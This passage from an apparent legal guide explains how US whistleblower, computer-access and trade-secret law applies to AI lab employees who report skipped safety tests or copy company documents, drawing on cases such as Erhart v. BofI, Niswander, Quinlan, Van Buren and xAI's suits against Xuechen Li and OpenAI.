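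Section 806 already sets the burden of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend for AI whistleblowers, so the employee only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she doesn't have to prove that the company meant to retaliate. The company also can't make her give up the claim in advance or force her to arbitrate it. But she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the punishment. Somers missed that deadline, which is one reason his case depended on Dodd-Frank.

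Section 806 still requires a link to fraud, so "This model is dangerous and we haven't tested it" is probably not a protected report. "We told investors that we run this test before every release, and we didn't run it" probably is, if she reasonably believes it. The researcher should therefore name the statement to investors in her message to her manager and in any later memo. A listed company's prospectus and regular reports stay in the SEC's public database, so the evidence of what they told investors won't disappear.

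Anthropic is the first of the two companies to reach this stage. Anthropic (2026) filed its public registration statement on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Section 806 began to apply around the time of the sale, when the registration took effect. An employee who raised a concern and was punished for it in the summer would normally have had to rely on Dodd-Frank or state law.

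OpenAI is still private. It confidentially submitted a draft registration in June, a week after Anthropic did (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). A confidential draft does not bring a company under section 806. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Two weeks later, its chairman, Bret Taylor, described going public as something OpenAI would "obviously consider in the future" (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*).

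Staff at some other developers already have this protection. Google and Meta have been public for years, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, went public in June. US courts have generally not applied section 806 to people who work abroad, so it may not help Google DeepMind's staff in London.

Until OpenAI goes public, an employee who believes it has misled investors should write to the SEC before she tells her manager, or at least before the company has time to react. At Anthropic, she can go to her manager first, as long as she can later prove what she told him.

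## Copying company files: Erhart v. BofI and the courts' tests

The SEC's rule leaves open whether an employee who reports to the agency may take company files. Judges have decided this case by case, mostly in disputes over discrimination or financial fraud. One of the longest was between Charles Erhart and BofI, the bank that fired him.

### What Erhart took

Erhart joined BofI Federal Bank in San Diego as an internal auditor in September 2013, when he was 27. He signed a confidentiality agreement that barred him from disclosing the bank's confidential information and required him to return any records containing it when he left.

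He soon found conduct he thought was illegal, including a misleading answer to an SEC subpoena and late payments into employees' retirement plans. His direct supervisor, Jonathan Ball, took his concerns seriously, but some senior managers did not. According to a 2023 Southern District of California order in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* that recounts the trial evidence, someone asked him to remove a negative finding from an audit report because it "could be discoverable in a class-action lawsuit". After he put his concerns in writing, he got a worse performance evaluation, which suggested that he rely less on email. Erhart also said that the bank repeatedly told its auditors not to create written evidence of illegal conduct.

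In early 2015 he contacted the SEC twice. On 5 March, Ball walked out of his job while the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), was examining the bank. Erhart called in sick the next day and contacted the OCC. Over the weekend he wrote up his concerns in 10 to 15 pages and emailed them to the regulator.

He had also emailed some company files to his personal Gmail account, printed audit reports and customers' account details, and downloaded regulators' letters and parts of loan files to his own computer. On 6 March he emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers, for safekeeping. Six days later he copied more files to a USB drive. He opened some of the documents on his girlfriend's computer because it had software that his lacked. His mother opened the email briefly but did not share it with anyone, and his girlfriend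 never looked at the files.

Erhart said he feared the bank would destroy the records. He had heard it was breaking into the locked cabinets at his workstation, and the jury later heard evidence that the bank had opened them and found an unfavourable memo about its chief executive.

BofI dismissed him in June 2015, saying he had failed to return from medical leave. He sued in October, The New York Times reported the lawsuit the next day, and shares in the bank's parent company fell 30%. Within days the bank countersued. Its claims eventually included breach of the confidentiality agreement, breach of the duty of loyalty, conversion (wrongfully treating someone else's property as one's own), and violations of federal and California computer-crime laws. It also accused him of deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop.

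### The 2017 ruling

Erhart argued that whistleblower law excused what he had done. The bank asked Judge Cynthia Bashant to reject that defence before trial, and she mostly refused. *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (S.D. Cal. 2017) explains her reasons.

Under California law, a court won't enforce a contract term if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Bashant found that the bank had a strong interest in enforcement, because confidentiality agreements help companies protect trade secrets and banks have a legal duty to guard their customers' personal information. She weighed this interest against the state and federal laws that protect whistleblowers, and then considered each of Erhart's actions.

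The judge refused to enforce the agreement against Erhart's reports to the SEC and the OCC. Copying the files was harder to excuse. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California had ruled in the case of Mary Cafasso, who copied almost eleven gigabytes of data from General Dynamics, a defence contractor, after looking only at the file names. The appeals court saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but left open whether to adopt one, because no sensible exception would cover copying on that scale. It said anyone relying on one would have to show that taking the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim.

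Bashant adopted that test. Erhart said that every document related to a specific allegation and that he had properly opened each one during his audits. Bashant had seen lists of the files, and many appeared to be related, so she left the question for the jury.

The judge also left it to the jury to decide whether Erhart was justified in emailing a spreadsheet to his mother. The bank could not enforce the agreement against him if the spreadsheet was relevant to his reports and he sent it because he reasonably feared that the bank would destroy the information. Otherwise the bank could recover damages. It helped Erhart that his mother had nothing to gain from the information.

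None of the statutes Erhart relied on protected leaks to the press. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors with authority over the problem. But the bank had shown only that Erhart and his lawyer communicated with a reporter, not that they gave the reporter confidential information. Bashant also allowed Erhart to disclose bank information in his public complaint as far as he reasonably needed to state his claim.

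Bashant decided only that a jury might excuse the taking of customers' personal data, so the law firm White and Williams overstated the ruling when it wrote that the decision in essence approved the taking. But the criticism is partly fair, since she could have ruled that emailing strangers' Social Security numbers to a relative is never reasonable.

### What the jury decided

The case reached a jury in 2022. The jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, including breach of contract and both computer claims. According to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower sues bank employer*, the verdict came on 18 May. The jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 because the bank's chief executive had told investors that Erhart was incompetent. A second jury decided against punitive damages.

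Erhart could not claim his lost pay because he had never given the bank an estimate of it during discovery. An employee who keeps evidence of wrongdoing should therefore also keep payslips and job-search records. The court also awarded him $2.4 million for his lawyers' fees, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023).

The bank appealed and lost in February 2025, more than nine years after Erhart sued. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), the Ninth Circuit noted that BofI had offered no evidence of ever firing anyone else for failing to return from medical leave. It also said the jury could treat the bank's separate lawsuits against Erhart's mother and former girlfriend as a sign of hostility towards him. Those lawsuits also show that a relative who keeps files for an employee may need a lawyer.

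The appeal did not concern the copying, and the decision is not binding precedent. The jury also did not explain why it rejected the contract claim. Erhart's victory is encouraging for employees who copy selectively, but other judges are not obliged to excuse them.

### Niswander and the six factors

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, set out a more widely used test in *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company* (2008). Kathleen Niswander, a claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a class action accusing her employer of paying women less than men. She believed her supervisor was retaliating against her for joining.

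Her lawyers asked her for any documents that might help. She had none about unequal pay, so she sent them emails about her performance and several claim files. The claim files contained policyholders' personal information. They didn't show any retaliation, but they reminded her of times when she thought it had happened. When the company learned what she had sent, it fired her for breaking its privacy policy.

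The court asked whether handing over the documents was reasonable, and it considered six factors:

1. How the employee obtained the documents.
2. To whom she gave them.
3. What they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her claim.
4. Why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a discovery request.
5. The scope of the employer's privacy policy.
6. Whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

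Niswander lost. She had received the files through her job and gave them only to her lawyers, but these facts helped her very little because she had searched through the files for evidence of retaliation. The court also remarked that "she could have taken notes of the incidents" instead of handing over policyholders' information.

This is the best judicial support for the contemporaneous memo. Niswander used the files only to jog her memory, and a note does that just as well. But a note is a poorer substitute when the document itself is the proof. If a test log shows that nobody ran a test, an employee's note that she saw the log still leaves the jury to decide whether to believe her.

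The judges disagreed about how much the sixth factor should count. Judge David McKeague thought that an employee who can preserve the evidence without breaking the policy must do so. Judge Ronald Gilman, who wrote the main opinion, replied that taking confidential documents to a lawyer for advice might sometimes be reasonable even then. They didn't need to settle the point, because nearly every factor weighed against Niswander.

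The insurer had also sued her for conversion, but the trial judge rejected that claim and it did not appeal. An employer can therefore have good grounds to dismiss someone for taking files but no claim against them for damages.

### Quinlan and the risk that a document disappears

New Jersey's highest court adapted these factors two years later. Joyce Quinlan was a senior human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, an engineering company, when it promoted a man she considered less qualified and made him her boss. She searched files she could open as part of her job and copied more than 1,800 pages for her lawyers, some containing colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers. She then sued for sex discrimination. The company learned of the copying during the lawsuit but kept her on.

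Later, she received her new boss's performance appraisal in the ordinary course of her work. It criticised him in several areas, so she copied it for her lawyers, who used it while questioning him under oath. Curtiss-Wright soon fired her and accused her of theft.

In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the company could fire Quinlan for copying documents, including an appraisal, but not for her lawyers' use of that appraisal in her discrimination case. The trial judge had asked the jury which was the real reason for the firing, and the jury had sided with Quinlan. The Supreme Court restored the jury's retaliation verdict, which had come with an award of more than $4 million in past and future pay, and sent the case back to the New Jersey Appellate Division.

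The court's version of the test has seven factors, because it added the purpose of the state's discrimination law. On preservation, the court said an employee has a stronger reason to copy a document if the employer would probably have destroyed it or "discarded it in the ordinary course of business". A thirty-day deletion setting fits that description well. Under the test, the judge should still ask why the employee didn't just describe the document to her lawyer so that the lawyer could request it.

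Under the court's reasoning, a chat thread that is about to expire therefore carries more weight than a report on a permanent server. But the decision concerned New Jersey's discrimination law, and a judge elsewhere need not apply it to a warning about an AI model.

### Vannoy, JDS Uniphase and the fraud cases

Courts have reached very different results in disputes involving the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia enforced a confidentiality agreement against a former employee who claimed retaliation under the Act. The judge wrote that whistleblower protection did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" in the hope of finding something useful. The judge reasoned that otherwise almost any employee could ignore a confidentiality agreement and find a legal justification later.

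In *Vannoy v. Celanese*, an employee who administered a chemical company's expense reimbursements had sent himself company files, including the Social Security numbers of about 1,600 employees. He reported his concerns internally and to the tax authorities' whistleblower programme. An administrative judge dismissed his complaint, but in 2011 the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board sent it back for a hearing. The board saw a tension between companies' legitimate confidentiality policies and the programmes Congress uses to encourage people to bring confidential information to the government. After the hearing, the judge found that the Act protected him.

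Vannoy's result is surprising given how sensitive the data was, and employees should be careful about relying on it. It comes from an administrative case and doesn't bind the federal courts. Bashant's reasoning in Erhart's case falls between the two decisions. Like the Virginia judge, she applied California contract law, but instead of treating all copying as theft, she asked whether Erhart had chosen his documents with care.

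### What separates wins from losses

The cases don't produce a reliable formula, but employees who win tend to have a few things in common.

Employees whom courts have protected usually had access to the document through their work. Kempcke, a manager at Monsanto, found papers on his company computer that he thought revealed a plan to remove older managers. Monsanto fired him for refusing to return them, and an appeals court let his retaliation claim proceed. O'Day, an employee of McDonnell Douglas Helicopter, searched his supervisor's desk after being passed over for promotion and copied a confidential list ranking employees for layoff. He lost, although the list was arguably as relevant to his age discrimination claim as Kempcke's papers were to Kempcke's.

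The document also needs a clear connection to the concern. Niswander's documents had no clear connection to the unequal pay claim in her class action, whereas Erhart could match each file to something he had reported. An employee who can't say what a particular page proves will struggle to show that she needed it.

Quantity matters partly because it shows whether the employee selected documents for a reason. Cafasso took tens of thousands of pages without reading them. Erhart also took many documents, but he could explain why. No court has set a safe number of pages, and a single page could cause serious harm if it contained a password or a method of attack.

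Giving documents to a lawyer or a regulator is much safer than giving them to a colleague. O'Day showed the layoff list to a colleague whose name was on it, which helped decide the case against him. Erhart emailed a file to his mother, but that exception depended on her doing nothing with it and on his fear that the bank would destroy it.

An employee who relies on that fear needs evidence for it. In *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016), an appeals court upheld a finding that a woman who forwarded selected documents to her home account had reasonably feared her colleagues would shred relevant documents. The company's general counsel had also directed her to gather material to support her complaint. An AI lab employee could use a note of a channel's deletion setting, or a preservation letter that the company ignored, as evidence.

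Copying can reduce an award even when the retaliation claim succeeds. If the company discovers during the lawsuit that the employee took files, it can argue that it would have fired her for that anyway. If a court accepts this, it normally won't reinstate her, and it counts her lost pay only up to the day the company found out. The Deltek employee defeated this argument because her selection of files was reasonable.

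### When taking documents becomes a criminal matter

Quinlan's victory did not keep a grand jury from indicting Ivonne Saavedra, a New Jersey school-board employee, for theft and official misconduct. She had sued the board for discrimination and retaliation, and prosecutors alleged that she had taken 367 confidential documents, including 69 originals. Some of the documents contained pupils' educational and medical information.

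In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), New Jersey's highest court let the prosecution go ahead. The factors in Quinlan's case help a civil court decide whether an employer may punish an employee, but they don't stop the state from prosecuting her. Saavedra, who had sued her employer, could still argue to a jury that she honestly believed she had a right to take the documents.

Theft laws also apply to staff at private AI companies, though charges of official misconduct apply only to public servants. Taking an original is harder to defend than making a copy because it deprives the employer of the record. Keeping company equipment is harder to defend for the same reason. The Employer Handbook's *Ctrl-Alt-Delete that theory* describes a man whom police arrested after he refused to return a university's laptop. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but he lost his claim that the university had sought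 his arrest in retaliation for a discrimination complaint.

### Computer-access law after Van Buren

Companies often add a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits both breaking into a computer and exceeding authorised access to one. Until 2021, some courts applied this to employees who opened files they were allowed to open but did so for a purpose their employer had forbidden. On that reading, a researcher who opened a test log to report her company could have committed a federal crime.

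The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The court held that someone exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their reasons for opening the ones they are entitled to use. The majority pointed out that under the rejected reading, an employee could commit a crime by sending a personal email from a work computer.

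A researcher who opens the test log with her own login, in a folder her job lets her use, should therefore not be liable under this part of the Act. Copying the log may still breach her contract or give the company a trade-secret claim. The justices also left open whether a written policy alone can put a folder off limits, or whether there must be a technical barrier. A company could argue that a rule restricting a folder to a named team was enough.

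The decision doesn't help someone who borrows a colleague's password. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a former executive whose associates had used a current employee's login after the company revoked their own access. A former employee whose account still works might not be allowed to use it.

The Act also prohibits intentionally damaging computers or data without authorisation, and BofI relied on this provision when it accused Erhart of deleting files. *Van Buren* did not concern deletion. An employee who wipes a work laptop before returning it may face this claim as well as an accusation of spoliation, even if she only meant to remove personal photographs.

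State laws can also go further than federal law. California's computer-crime statute prohibits knowingly accessing a computer and taking or copying data without permission. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that someone with a valid login can violate it. Most of the leading AI companies are in California, so *Van Buren* protects their employees less than it first appears to.

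### The employers' side

Employers have good reasons to object to these exceptions. Erhart's mother had no duty to protect the customers whose Social Security numbers he sent her, and those customers would have borne the harm if someone had broken into her email account. An AI company can make a similar argument about an evaluation file that contains instructions for misusing a model, because an employee's home computer is probably easier to hack than the company's network.

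The tests are also hard to apply in advance. *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010), by Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, called the test in Quinlan's case "murky". A manager who discovers the copying has to decide within days whether to discipline the employee, but a judge may take years to decide whether the copying was reasonable. The uncertainty affects the employee at least as much, because she has to judge whether copying is reasonable before she does it and usually has less legal help.

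Employers also worry that protection will encourage people to search for documents to use against them, just in case. The judges who ruled against O'Day shared that concern and wrote that the law against age discrimination is not "an insurance policy" for employees who break company rules. The New Jersey judges answered that copying would remain risky enough to discourage most people. That seems right, since Quinlan won her case but lost her job and had to go through a second trial after the first jury could not agree.

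Employers' best argument against copying is that employees can get the documents through discovery. A company has a much stronger case against an employee who copied records relevant to a safety complaint if it kept those records itself, because discovery generally begins only after someone sues and can't recover a file that the company lawfully deleted the year before. Judge Bashant accepted that copying can protect evidence from destruction before an investigation starts, and she cited the shredding of Enron documents.

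### Two engineers and an evaluation

The following example is an illustration. No known court decision involves an AI lab employee who copied safety evaluations, and the factors come from a discrimination case.

Ruth and Daniel are engineers at an AI company that has told investors it runs five safety tests before every release. Both know the team ran only three. Ruth keeps a two-page evaluation summary that lists the tests and marks two of them "not run". Daniel exports the entire project folder, about 9,000 files, to a personal drive. Each gives the material only to a lawyer.

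Ruth received the summary by email because she helped to write it, so she obtained it innocently. Daniel's login gives him access to the whole folder, which probably protects him from the federal claim that he exceeded his authorised access. But he had never opened most of the files, and under *Niswander* a judge would treat the export as a search for evidence.

Both engineers gave the material to the same recipient, and the choice of recipient weighs in their favor. If either had given it to a friend at a competing laboratory, this factor would have weighed heavily against that engineer.

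Ruth and Daniel differ most clearly in what they copied. Ruth's summary is confidential, but it bears directly on what the company told investors and reveals little about how the model works. Daniel's folder contains the same summary, along with attack prompts, training settings, colleagues' performance notes and emails from the company's lawyers. The company has a strong interest in protecting the additional material, and hardly any of it helps show that two tests were missing.

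Ruth can explain why she needed the summary. Daniel says he wanted to be thorough, which makes his case sound a lot like Cafasso. Answering a discovery request might have given them extra support, but neither was doing so.

The company's policy forbids staff to move any internal document outside its systems, and both engineers broke it. Ruth could point out that colleagues regularly email themselves summaries to read at home and that nobody has objected. Under *Quinlan*, a judge could consider that. The argument would help Daniel much less, because he exported 9,000 files, which nobody does regularly.

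Ruth's weakest point is the sixth factor. She could have written down the summary's title, date and location, and her lawyer could have asked the company to preserve it. If the summary was in a permanent archive, a judge who agreed with McKeague would probably rule against her for this reason alone. Her position is stronger if the company deletes such emails after thirty days and she has already seen an earlier summary disappear, and stronger still if she asked for the summary to be kept and her manager refused. Daniel can make the same argument about the summary, but not about the thousands of other files.

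Ruth therefore has a reasonable case and Daniel almost certainly doesn't, although both were right about the missing tests. Ruth's case also depends on the company's statement to investors, which could make her report a protected disclosure about fraud. If the company had promised nothing and no law required the tests, she might have no whistleblower statute to weigh against her confidentiality agreement, even though she chose her two pages carefully.

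## Trade-secret claims and the immunity for telling a lawyer or an official

Ruth, the engineer who kept a two-page evaluation summary, gave it only to her lawyer. Under the courts' tests for copying, a judge would weigh that along with several other factors, but it matters much more in trade-secret law. Since May 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code has given people immunity from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress created this immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which also lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets.

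### What an AI lab can claim as a trade secret

Information can be a trade secret only if its secrecy makes it valuable. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the clearest example, since anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Training recipes, meaning the data mixtures, settings and techniques a lab has found to work, also qualify until the lab publishes them.

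Labs may claim much more than that. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by Sarah Tishler from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes what xAI listed as trade secrets when it amended its complaint against OpenAI in October 2025. The list included Grok's source code, data-centre cabling and supplier prices, but also xAI's methods for safety tuning and its confidential performance metrics. Tishler cautions that some confidential information about an AI system doesn't qualify as a trade secret, and that companies tend to claim too much.

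Unreleased evaluation results are harder to classify. Competitors could learn what to expect from a score showing how well a new model finds software vulnerabilities, so the score probably qualifies as a trade secret until the company publishes it. A report on how testers got past the model's safeguards probably qualifies too. The fact that a team skipped its cyber test is different, because the value that counts is what other people could gain from the information, not the embarrassment the company avoids by keeping it secret. The company might argue that a competitor could use the fact to win its customers, but that argument seems weak. Ruth's summary, with two tests marked "not run", is therefore a borderline trade secret or not one at all.

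A company also has to be specific about what is secret. xAI asked a court to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge refused in March 2026, citing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Because xAI was challenging a statute, the ruling is only indirect evidence of how a judge would treat a trade-secret claim against an employee.

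An employee's confidentiality agreement can cover information with no commercial value, so it may bar her from sharing a finding that isn't a trade secret.

### What section 1833(b) requires

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets several conditions, and an employee who relies on a private disclosure must meet all of them.

She must make the disclosure in confidence. Lawyers have a duty to keep clients' information secret, so telling a lawyer in private normally meets this requirement. With an official, she should mark the material as confidential and say that it may contain trade secrets. If she gives a file to a politician's office hoping that someone there will publish it, she will struggle to argue that she made the disclosure in confidence.

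The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. The employee may reach the official "directly or indirectly", which probably covers sending the material to the SEC through a lawyer. Before 2016 the statute protected reports only to a government body with lawful authority over the violation. Congress dropped that requirement, which helps an employee who can't tell which agency is responsible for AI. Foreign regulators, journalists and private safety organisations do not qualify.

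The immunity applies only if the employee's sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she sends a test log to her lawyer and also uses it to impress a new employer, the company can argue that she had another purpose. Hoping for an SEC award probably doesn't disqualify her, because Congress created the awards to encourage reports.

The immunity covers disclosures about a suspected violation of any law, but not about a danger that breaks no law. The researcher who objected to the skipped cyber test should therefore name the law she has in mind, such as the ban on misleading investors, when she first writes to her lawyer. That message is privileged, so the company normally can't see it, but she could reveal it later if the company disputes her purpose.

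The statute also lets a person put a trade secret in a complaint or other court document if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files every document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order. An AI researcher who put a training method in a public complaint, as Charles Erhart did with bank information, would have no immunity for that filing.

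Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs an employee's use of confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy on reporting violations. Contractors and consultants count as employees here, so the duty can cover outside testers at AI labs. It applies to contracts signed or updated since 11 May 2016. Under the DTSA, an employer can't recover attorney fees or exemplary damages (an extra sum for deliberate theft) from an employee it didn't notify. In *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), a federal court in Michigan denied both for this reason, according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, an article for employers.

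This penalty is mild, since the company can still sue and win ordinary damages. The missing notice also doesn't cancel the confidentiality agreement. An employee should still check for the notice, because its absence affects how much a trade-secret claim could cost her.

The immunity doesn't excuse anything that another law prohibits, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Apple's July 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleges that Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer, kept a company laptop and exploited an authentication bug to reach Apple's network folders after he left, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026). Liu wasn't a whistleblower, but someone who did the same to collect safety evidence would be liable for the unauthorized access even if she gave every file to the SEC.

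### What the immunity leaves open

The immunity applies only to trade-secret law. A company can still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement, for conversion, or under computer-access laws. The employee would have to rely on a whistleblower statute or persuade the judge, as Erhart did, that public policy excuses her actions. Rule 21F-17 bars a company from using the agreement to block a report to the SEC, but no equivalent federal rule covers everything an employee might tell a lawyer.

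The text also protects the "disclosure" of a trade secret but does not mention copying one. A company can therefore accuse an employee of acquiring a secret by improper means before she disclosed it to anybody. Few people can show a lawyer a document without first having a copy, so a judge who let such a claim succeed would leave the immunity with little effect. But the company has an argument, particularly if she got the file in a way her job didn't allow.

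Criminal prosecution is less likely for someone whose only aim is to report. Under the U.S. Code, theft of trade secrets, including unauthorised copying and downloading, carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Copying a test log before leaving for a competitor might fit that description, but copying it for a regulator doesn't fit it well.

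The immunity does not cover disclosure to the press. If the researcher gives the same log to her lawyer and to a newspaper, the company could cite the disclosure to the newspaper as evidence that she never acted solely to report a violation.

### Early rulings on the immunity

Soon after Congress passed the DTSA, federal trial courts began to disagree about how easily an employee could use the immunity to end a case. IPWatchdog compares four of the early rulings.

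| Case | What the employee took | Who sued first | Immunity at the start of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unum v. Loftus* (2016) | Boxes of documents and a laptop | Employer | Not granted |
| *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) | More than 22,000 pages | Employee | Granted |
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | A laptop and emailed files | Employer | Not granted |
| *Argos v. Young* (2019) | Printed and photographed documents | Employer | Not granted |

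Timothy Loftus was a director at the insurance company Unum. In September 2016 Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Later that week he took boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer, who told Unum that they might be relevant to government inquiries and that he had secured them to prevent their destruction. Unum sued for trade-secret theft and conversion.

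Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the trade-secret claims because of the immunity. The judge refused because Loftus had filed no whistleblower lawsuit and nobody had yet examined what the documents contained or whether he had given all of them to his lawyer. The judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy every copy, and give nothing to anyone else without permission. He also found that Unum would probably win its conversion claim.

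Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* that this defeated the purpose of the law, because Congress wrote the immunity to spare whistleblowers a trade-secret lawsuit. The absence of a public lawsuit also shows little, because whistleblowers who report fraud against the government file their cases under seal. In Menell's view, once an employee swears that he gave documents to a lawyer only to investigate a violation, the company should have to produce concrete evidence that he did something else with them.

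Menell is right that a company can hardly know why an employee saw a lawyer, and that the order seemed to stop Loftus from giving the documents even to the government. But the statute doesn't contain the procedure he proposes. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the start, the judge generally has to accept the facts in the complaint, in this case Unum's, as true. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better by first filing an answer with his own facts and then asking for judgment.

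Wendy Christian sued her former employer, Lannett, for sex and disability discrimination. During discovery, her lawyers produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had kept and given to them. Lannett countersued, claiming that the pages contained trade secrets. The judge dismissed the DTSA claim because Christian had given the documents to her lawyers under a discovery order in her own case alleging violations of federal law. According to Trading Secrets, a law firm's blog, this seems to have been the first time a court dismissed a claim because of the immunity.

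The ruling was less generous than the number of pages makes it look. Few employees will have a discovery order to rely on, and Lannett offered no facts to suggest that Christian or her lawyers meant to use the secrets. The company had also accused her of showing documents to her husband, but that happened in 2013, before the DTSA existed. The immunity covers disclosures to officials and attorneys, and a husband is usually neither. The ruling is more useful to employees because the judge applied the immunity to an ordinary discrimination case, so a person doesn't need to have uncovered a large fraud.

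Christopher Young's case shows what happens when an employee takes more than the report needs. He worked for Argos, a concrete company, and in 2013 filed a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf accusing the company of price-fixing. Argos said he had secretly printed documents, photographed emails and recorded private conversations. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to take over the case, and his lawyer moved to drop it in 2016. Argos fired him around that time. He joined a competitor, and two years later Argos sued them both.

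Young could point to a whistleblower lawsuit, but the judge still refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because Argos alleged that much of what he took was unrelated to price-fixing. Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) calls the ruling sound, but warns that the immunity would offer little protection if an employer could defeat it merely by alleging that some documents were irrelevant. The firm also suspects that the long delay points to retaliation. Young's job at a competitor put him in a worse position than someone who does nothing with a file except give it to a lawyer.

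Each of the three refusals left open whether the employee had immunity, but the employee had to keep defending the case, which may be enough to ruin someone without a rich employer behind them. IPWatchdog advises companies to sue first for this reason. An employee who expects a claim should ask her lawyer early whether to file her own case or send a written report to an agency. She should also keep her selection of documents small. Ruth's lawyer could explain both of her pages in a paragraph, but Daniel's 9,000 files would give the company thousands of irrelevant documents to list.

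### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Trade-secret suits at AI labs have mostly concerned engineers who changed jobs. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early Grok engineer. He is not known to have claimed he was reporting anything, so his case shows what a lab can do when the immunity isn't at issue.

According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleges that Li copied documents from his work laptop to a personal system on the day he got access to about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document. When he left, he signed a statement that he had returned company property and deleted any copies, which xAI says was false.

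A whistleblower who has given a document to her lawyer can face the same problem when she leaves, because her exit papers may include such a certificate. If she signs it, the company can use the false statement to attack everything else she says, so she needs her lawyer's advice before signing.

The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is for breach of Li's confidentiality agreement, a kind of claim that section 1833(b) doesn't cover. On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender the personal devices and online accounts he had created or used since joining xAI, along with the passwords, for up to 14 days so that forensic examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He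 also had to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information and return anything on paper, including notepads. He could not delete anything himself, and he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone.

A court could impose similar terms on an employee who had kept evidence of a safety problem. A handwritten memo about the skipped test might count as confidential information under the contract, and she would then have to hand it over to the company it criticizes. An examiner might also delete the only surviving copy of a chat thread. Her lawyer should tell the judge about the whistleblower report at once and ask that a neutral examiner or the court keep a complete copy. Li's order did let him withhold privileged material, such as communications with his lawyers, if he listed it and arranged for an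 outside examiner to produce the rest with redactions.

Li also faces a criminal investigation. According to his court filings, as Tishler describes them, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and took phones, computers and notebooks. His lawyers argued that identifying his devices and accounts would give prosecutors evidence against him. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to attend a deposition but could invoke his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination question by question. Tishler notes that xAI could ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence.

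Lin set a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction for 2 December 2025. xAI's case against Li does not appear to have reached a final judgment, and there appear to be no public criminal charges against him.

### Why xAI's suit against OpenAI failed

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired eight of its employees as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her remark that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI had described what its engineers did before they left, but not how OpenAI had encouraged the theft or used the secrets. The restraining order against Li made that harder to show, because OpenAI withdrew its offer to him and he never worked there.

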